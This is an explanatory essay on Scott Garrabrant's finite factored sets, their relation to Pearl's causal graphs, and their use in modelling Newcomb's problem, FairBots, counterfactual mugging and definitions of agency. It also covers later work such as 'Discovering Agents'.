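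Probabilities of exactly one half can arise by construction. In a comment on *Finite Factored Sets*, cousin_it suggested asking whether people are taller than the median and whether they are older than the median, so that half of them fall on each side of each question. Whether a person's two answers match is then independent of each answer, however closely height and age are related. The method would put height before age and also age before height. Garrabrant replied that people should avoid probabilities of one half in this framework unless they have a specific reason to use them. He suggested explaining these independences separately by adding symmetries to the theory, such as swapping the two answers of a factor, though the fundamental theorem would then no longer be enough.

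The failure also affects Garrabrant's hope of inferring a logical order from the probabilities that logical induction assigns to mathematical statements. He expects four equally likely outcomes to occur often there, at least approximately, and doesn't know how to infer the order when they do.

Another of cousin_it's examples seems harder to answer. The first bit is whether someone has a car on Monday, and the second is whether they have one on Tuesday. Monday comes first, but the first bit is independent of whether the two bits match only if people without a car are exactly as likely to get one as people with a car are to lose it. Garrabrant answered that the independence implies the order, but not the other way around.

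That is correct, but cousin_it wanted to know why one exact equality should count as structure and another as coincidence. Garrabrant said this depends on the kind of model one has in mind, such as a causal graph, a factored set or a factored set with symmetries. We may have a physical reason to expect equal flip rates on a noisy line, but we have no such reason for car ownership. Users of the method seem to need this background knowledge, although Garrabrant hoped to make fewer assumptions than Pearl.

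Even with the right assumptions, the inference may be hard to automate. In 2021 Garrabrant didn't know whether a computer could always decide if an order follows from a given list of orthogonality facts. Nobody had found a limit on how large a model one would need to check.

### How different is this from Pearl?

Christiano described the framework in terms closer to Pearl's. A causal graph with N variables can be seen as having 2N, because each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise variable. Factored sets keep the noise variables as the factors and allow anything observable to be any function of them. Christiano thought history was the most natural way to recover something like causal structure from such a model, and he was inclined to accept the theory as a good generalization of Pearl's.

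He thought the emphasis on starting from factors instead of variables was "basically a red herring". In his view, the real changes were to allow deterministic relations and to replace the causal graph with one that links noise to observations. Garrabrant replied that graphs feel natural here only to someone coming from Pearl's work, and that he was excited about uses other than inference from data.

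Koen Holtman, who was doing his own research on machine learning agents, thought the name "finite factored sets" drew attention to the step of splitting the world into variables, where a different split may lead to a very different causal graph. He left open whether the name should stress that step, since much of Garrabrant's theory deals with a counterpart to the graph's arrows.

Garrabrant made a similar point to cousin_it about splitting. A study of smoking, tar and cancer could replace tar and cancer with the total amount of harmful material in the body and the proportion of tar to cancer. The choice matters in Pearl's framework, and Garrabrant says that nobody can observe which pair of variables is right. His own framework avoids this choice but, as Christiano describes it, assumes instead that everything observable comes from independent sources.

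### Ancestry in causal graphs, and the name "time"

In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues restated the theory using random variables instead of partitions and gave a new proof of the fundamental theorem. They also showed how to turn any causal graph into a factored set by giving each variable one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take.

In the garden example, rain has no causes and gets one factor. The sprinkler gets two, one for what it would do in wet weather and one for dry. The grass gets four, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler. The history of rain then has one factor, the history of the sprinkler has three, and the history of the grass has all seven. Each history is a proper subset of the next, so rain is strictly before the sprinkler, which is strictly before the grass.

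Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any causal graph can be translated into a factored set this way. One variable is strictly before another in the factored set exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second in the graph. The factored set also has exactly the independences that the graph implies. The reverse translation isn't always possible, because some factored sets have independences that no causal graph can match.

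The paper proves that X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that this justifies calling the order "structural time", but they leave the philosophical argument outside the paper's scope. They do offer the intuition that, when X is before Y, someone who learns the values of the factors one by one can always work out X no later than Y.

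In 2021 cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from such an order, given that it needn't agree with physical time or causality. Garrabrant began his reply under *Finite Factored Sets* with "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He suggested that an algorithm is more likely to know X without Y than Y without X, and that anything useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. These are facts about knowledge, and it isn't obvious why we should describe them in terms of time. He came closer to the essay when he added that agents collect information as they learn, so it makes sense for "later" to mean more information. But agents also forget, so in this sense Alice's knowledge moves earlier when she forgets her extra envelope.

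## The essay's loops redrawn with factored sets

Near the end of his 2021 paper, in a part he calls much more speculative than the rest, Garrabrant briefly returns to the essay's loops and says factored sets "possibly" provide the tools to straighten them out. He doesn't build a factored set for any of the essay's three cases. The factored sets below illustrate those cases using his definitions, but the factors and numbers are not his.

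### Newcomb's problem with three factors

Suppose three things can vary independently: whether the agent takes one box or both (a), whether the predictor errs (n, with probability 0.01), and a physical detail such as which hand the agent uses (r). The opaque box is full if the agent takes one box and the predictor is right, or if the agent takes both and the predictor is wrong.

The choice has only a in its history, while the contents of the box have a and n, so the choice is strictly before the contents, as the agent wants to think. Where the detailed act falls depends on how much its description includes. A million dollars in hundred-dollar bills weighs about ten kilograms, so an agent who lifts a full box strains more. The act has all three factors in its history if the description includes this strain, and only a and r if it doesn't.

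| Version | History of choice | History of contents | History of detailed act | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors possible, act registers the weight | a | a, n | a, n, r | Choice, then contents, then act |
| Errors possible, act doesn't register the weight | a | a, n | a, r | Choice first; neither contents nor act is before the other |
| No errors, act doesn't register the weight | a | a | a, r | Choice and contents tie, then act |

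The first version gives the timeline Garrabrant hoped for in the essay. The second gives only half of it, because a physicist would still say the box was full or empty before the agent moved. The third matches what Garrabrant told Filan about a perfect predictor. Histories don't depend on how likely an error is, so even one error in a billion puts the choice strictly first.

The essay set aside the question of how anyone could learn a logical order. The noisy-line method partly answers it here. Suppose 70% of agents take one box and the predictor is wrong about 1% of agents of either kind. Errors are then independent of the choice but not of the contents, because 0.3% of boxes are full by mistake, while independence would give about 0.7%. If the independence of errors and choice is structural, the choice must be strictly before the contents. But this only works if the two error rates are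 exactly equal. If the predictor were wrong about 1% of one-boxers and 2% of two-boxers, the method would not determine the order.

### From an order to a decision

To decide what to do, the agent also needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. Garrabrant suggests working this out by changing some factors and keeping the rest. Suppose the agent takes both boxes and the predictor is right. Changing only a keeps the predictor right, so the agent takes one box, finds it full and gets $999,000 more. Averaged over the predictor's errors, one box pays $990,000 and both boxes pay $11,000.

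Garrabrant calls a partition "counterfactable" if it carries all the information in the factors of its history, so that setting its value also sets theirs. The agent's choice is counterfactable. The contents of the box are not, because "suppose the box had been full" could mean that the agent chose differently or that the predictor erred. He also gives a weaker condition, which allows such ambiguity if it makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The contents fail this too, because with a full box a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

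Two-boxers argue that the agent should hold the contents fixed and vary the choice, which in this model requires changing a and n together. They can avoid this by using different factors: the agent's disposition when the predictor examines it, the predictor's error, and whether the agent departs from its disposition at the last moment. The choice then depends on the first and third factors, and the contents on the first and second. Neither the choice nor the contents is before the other, and changing the third factor alone changes the choice without changing the contents. Both models satisfy Garrabrant's definitions. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the predictor examined the choice itself or only something that usually leads to it, which is close to what one-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about.

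A commenter on *Saving Time* recalled a solution from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, in which the agent commits to taking one box before it faces the problem. The commenter pictured this as a causal graph where the commitment determines both how the box is filled and the later act, much as the choice does in the first model. The commenter also mentioned a paper by Roland Poellinger that keeps the causal graph but joins the act to the prediction with an undirected link. The link remains when someone intervenes on the act, so information can still pass from the act to the prediction.

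### Exact and mistaken forecasts

Garrabrant's example of an agent that drives to the store because it is going to eat also fits a three-factor model, as long as the agent is never wrong about eating. The factors are whether it eats (e), whether it drives or walks (k), and what the store has left (r). The agent goes to the store only if it is going to eat, so the trip has e and k in its history. If the food cools on a walk home, the meal in full detail has all three factors in its history. The bare fact of eating has only e in its history, so it comes before the trip, and the trip comes before the meal.

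If the store is sometimes closed, the expectation is no longer a coarse version of the meal, so the theorem that a coarse description is never later than a fine one doesn't apply. We could still put the expectation first by making it a factor on which both the trip and the meal depend. But an ordinary causal graph with two separate variables would give the same order, as with the umbrella.

In other cases, neither the forecast nor the outcome comes before the other, because neither one's history contains the other's. A rain forecast depends on the weather and on the forecaster's errors, while the evening's rainfall depends on the weather and on details the forecast leaves out. Garrabrant conceded to Filan that if the model is only a noisy approximation of what happens, there won't really be an arrow from the model to the outcome. Most human forecasts are noisy in this way, so the remedy covers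 much less of everyday agency than the essay suggests.

### Agents that see predictions of themselves

An agent that does the opposite of whatever prediction it sees creates no loop in a factored set. Its act and the prediction determine each other, so they are the same partition and have the same history. The difficulty is that the prediction is wrong in every world.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, separates such cases from measurements that disturb what they measure. A disturbing measurement gives the wrong answer about a fact that existed beforehand. But if someone asks a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no", there is no stable fact apart from the display. Ismael's *The Open Universe* argues that such self-reference makes an embedded agent's knowledge of its own future unstable, and that this helps explain why the future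 seems open to the agent.

Garrabrant gave Filan two reasons why such a prediction must leave something out. The agent could defy it, and it has to fit inside the agent. These reasons call for different omissions. To make the prediction fit, it is enough to drop detail. A program that runs for a thousand steps and takes one step to read each line of its own full record would have no steps left in which to choose, but it could easily read the single line "takes one box". A contrary agent could defy even that line, so the prediction must leave out the choice itself. It then no longer provides the coarse version of the action that Garrabrant wanted to put first. Putting the coarse version first therefore helps only with agents that don't set out to defy it.

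### Two FairBots in one possible world

The essay's third case, the two FairBots, fits factored sets worst. Once their code is fixed, Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate, and everything else about their runs is determined too, so only one world is possible. A set with one world has no factors, so every history is empty and every fact is before every other. The existence of a proof of cooperation is therefore before the two runs, but the runs are also before it.

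We can get an order by letting the programs vary. Suppose each program is, independently, either a FairBot or a program that always defects, and each FairBot searches through proofs in a random order. Both players cooperate if both are FairBots and otherwise both defect, so the two actions are the same partition, and its history contains the two programs' identities. The full run of each program also depends on its own random search order. Mutual cooperation is therefore strictly before both runs, and neither run is before the other. This matches the essay's picture, but the order comes from uncertainty about which programs are playing, while the essay's question was about two particular programs.

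For fixed programs, the worlds would have to include logically impossible ones that a reasoner hasn't yet ruled out, and the worlds would need probabilities. Garrabrant calls inferring such an order "logical causality". When he and his colleagues discovered logical induction, one of their first ideas was to feed its probabilities into Pearl's method. He now thinks this was doomed, because so many mathematical facts determine one another. He considers factored sets much closer to what he needs but "still far from ready", partly because of the trouble with equally likely outcomes.

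### What an agent can treat as observed

The paper has more to offer on a related question, which is when an agent may take what it sees for granted. Garrabrant represents the agent by a partition A, whose parts are its options, and everything the agent cares about by a partition W. The agent observes an event E, with respect to W, if two conditions hold:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
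2. If E doesn't happen, A is orthogonal to W.

In other words, the agent's choice can't affect whether E happens, and if E doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can therefore safely reason as though E were true. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin and asks the agent to pick a prize only if it lands heads. The pick doesn't influence the coin, and it has no effect if the coin lands tails, so the agent observes heads.

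The definition also covers questions with several answers. For these, the agent must be divisible into parts, one for each answer, such that each part's choice matters only when its answer is true.

In another version of Newcomb's problem, also from Drescher's book, both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the million dollars but doesn't observe them under Garrabrant's definition. The predictor fills the box according to what it expects the agent to do, so the agent's choice is in the history of the contents and the first condition fails. If the agent reasoned "the money is there, so I may as well take both", it would be treating the contents as settled when they depend on how it reasons.

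The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails can't change the coin, so the first condition holds. But its willingness to pay affects what it receives if the coin lands heads. Evaluated before the toss, an agent that pays on tails gains $4,950 on average, but an agent that reasons only about the world it sees would refuse to pay.

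Garrabrant's definition shows where the usual habit of reasoning only from what one sees is safe, and it separates two easily confused ways the habit can go wrong. It doesn't settle whether to pay. Garrabrant adds that an agent might assume orthogonality as an approximation. For example, an agent that sees heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds with tails.

### An order that changes with what is known

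Conditional time is the closest thing in the paper to the many connected systems of time that Garrabrant hoped for in the essay. It uses the same definition of "before", but with histories computed only among worlds where a given event has happened.

If we restrict the three-factor Newcomb model to the worlds in which the box is full, the question of what is in the box has only one answer, so its history is empty. In these worlds the choice reveals whether the predictor erred, so the history of the choice grows to a and n. The contents therefore come strictly before the choice, which is the physicist's order, although the choice comes first when all the worlds are included. The model thus contains both of the seemingly conflicting orders without a loop.

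The reversal is easy to produce, though, because any settled fact has an empty history and so comes before everything still open. Garrabrant says it isn't clear whether conditional time means anything philosophically, but he thinks it plausible.

Garrabrant has in mind using conditional time to help define an agent. He told Filan that factored sets had left him somewhat more confused about how to do this, because "time travel" makes less sense once the loops are gone. To save the slogan, he suggested that agency is where different notions of time disagree. Conditional time would supply those notions, but he hasn't said which event to condition on to get an agent's own order.

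### How later writers used the essay

GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, lists sixteen posts and comments that link to Garrabrant's essay, the latest from October 2023. Several announce or explain factored sets. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make the most substantial use of the essay in *Discovering Agents*. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and they say this "matches closely" Garrabrant's definition of agency.

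Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A quarter of the time, the mouse slips on ice and goes the opposite way from the one it chose. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.7 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone swaps the probabilities for the two squares and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. Kenton and colleagues therefore draw arrows from the rules that govern slipping and cheese to the mouse's decision rule, against the direction of time. MacDermott and colleagues later used the same two-layer picture for Mr Jones and his sprinkler.

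The paper keeps the slogan but drops the remedy, allowing loops among the rules and forbidding them only among the events themselves. It doesn't count an existing thermostat as an agent by itself, because the thermostat would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. It does count the thermostat together with its design process, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. The backward influence runs through whoever or whatever did the adapting, which here is the design process.

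*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this method depends on an arbitrary modeling choice. The same situation contains an agent if the modeler draws the layer of rules and no agent if the modeler leaves it out, though the two causal models are essentially the same. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that needs only an ordinary causal graph. Garrabrant's method faces a similar objection in Newcomb's problem, where the order depends on which factors the modeler picks.

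*Against Time in Agent Models*, the 2022 post under which Nesov developed his idea of logical time, doesn't discuss Garrabrant's essay in its main text. It argues against modelling an agent with a single clock. If two programs use the same database at once, the first program's two steps come in a fixed order, but either could fall before or after a given step of the second. No single timeline can represent this. The post concludes that time inside an agent made of many parts is a partial order, in which some steps are neither before nor after each other. Factored sets also give a partial order, in which the contents of the box are neither before nor after an act that doesn't register the weight. But the post represents its order with a causal graph, which Garrabrant had given up.

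In their 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues briefly return to the essay's concerns. They think a theory of causality that works across levels of description may help us understand agents as systems "whose actions are caused by their model of the consequences", and cite Kenton and colleagues for this view. More speculatively, they mention language models that seem to think about their own thinking, so that a high-level summary of their thoughts influences the thoughts it summarizes. They don't develop either idea or give a factored set for it.
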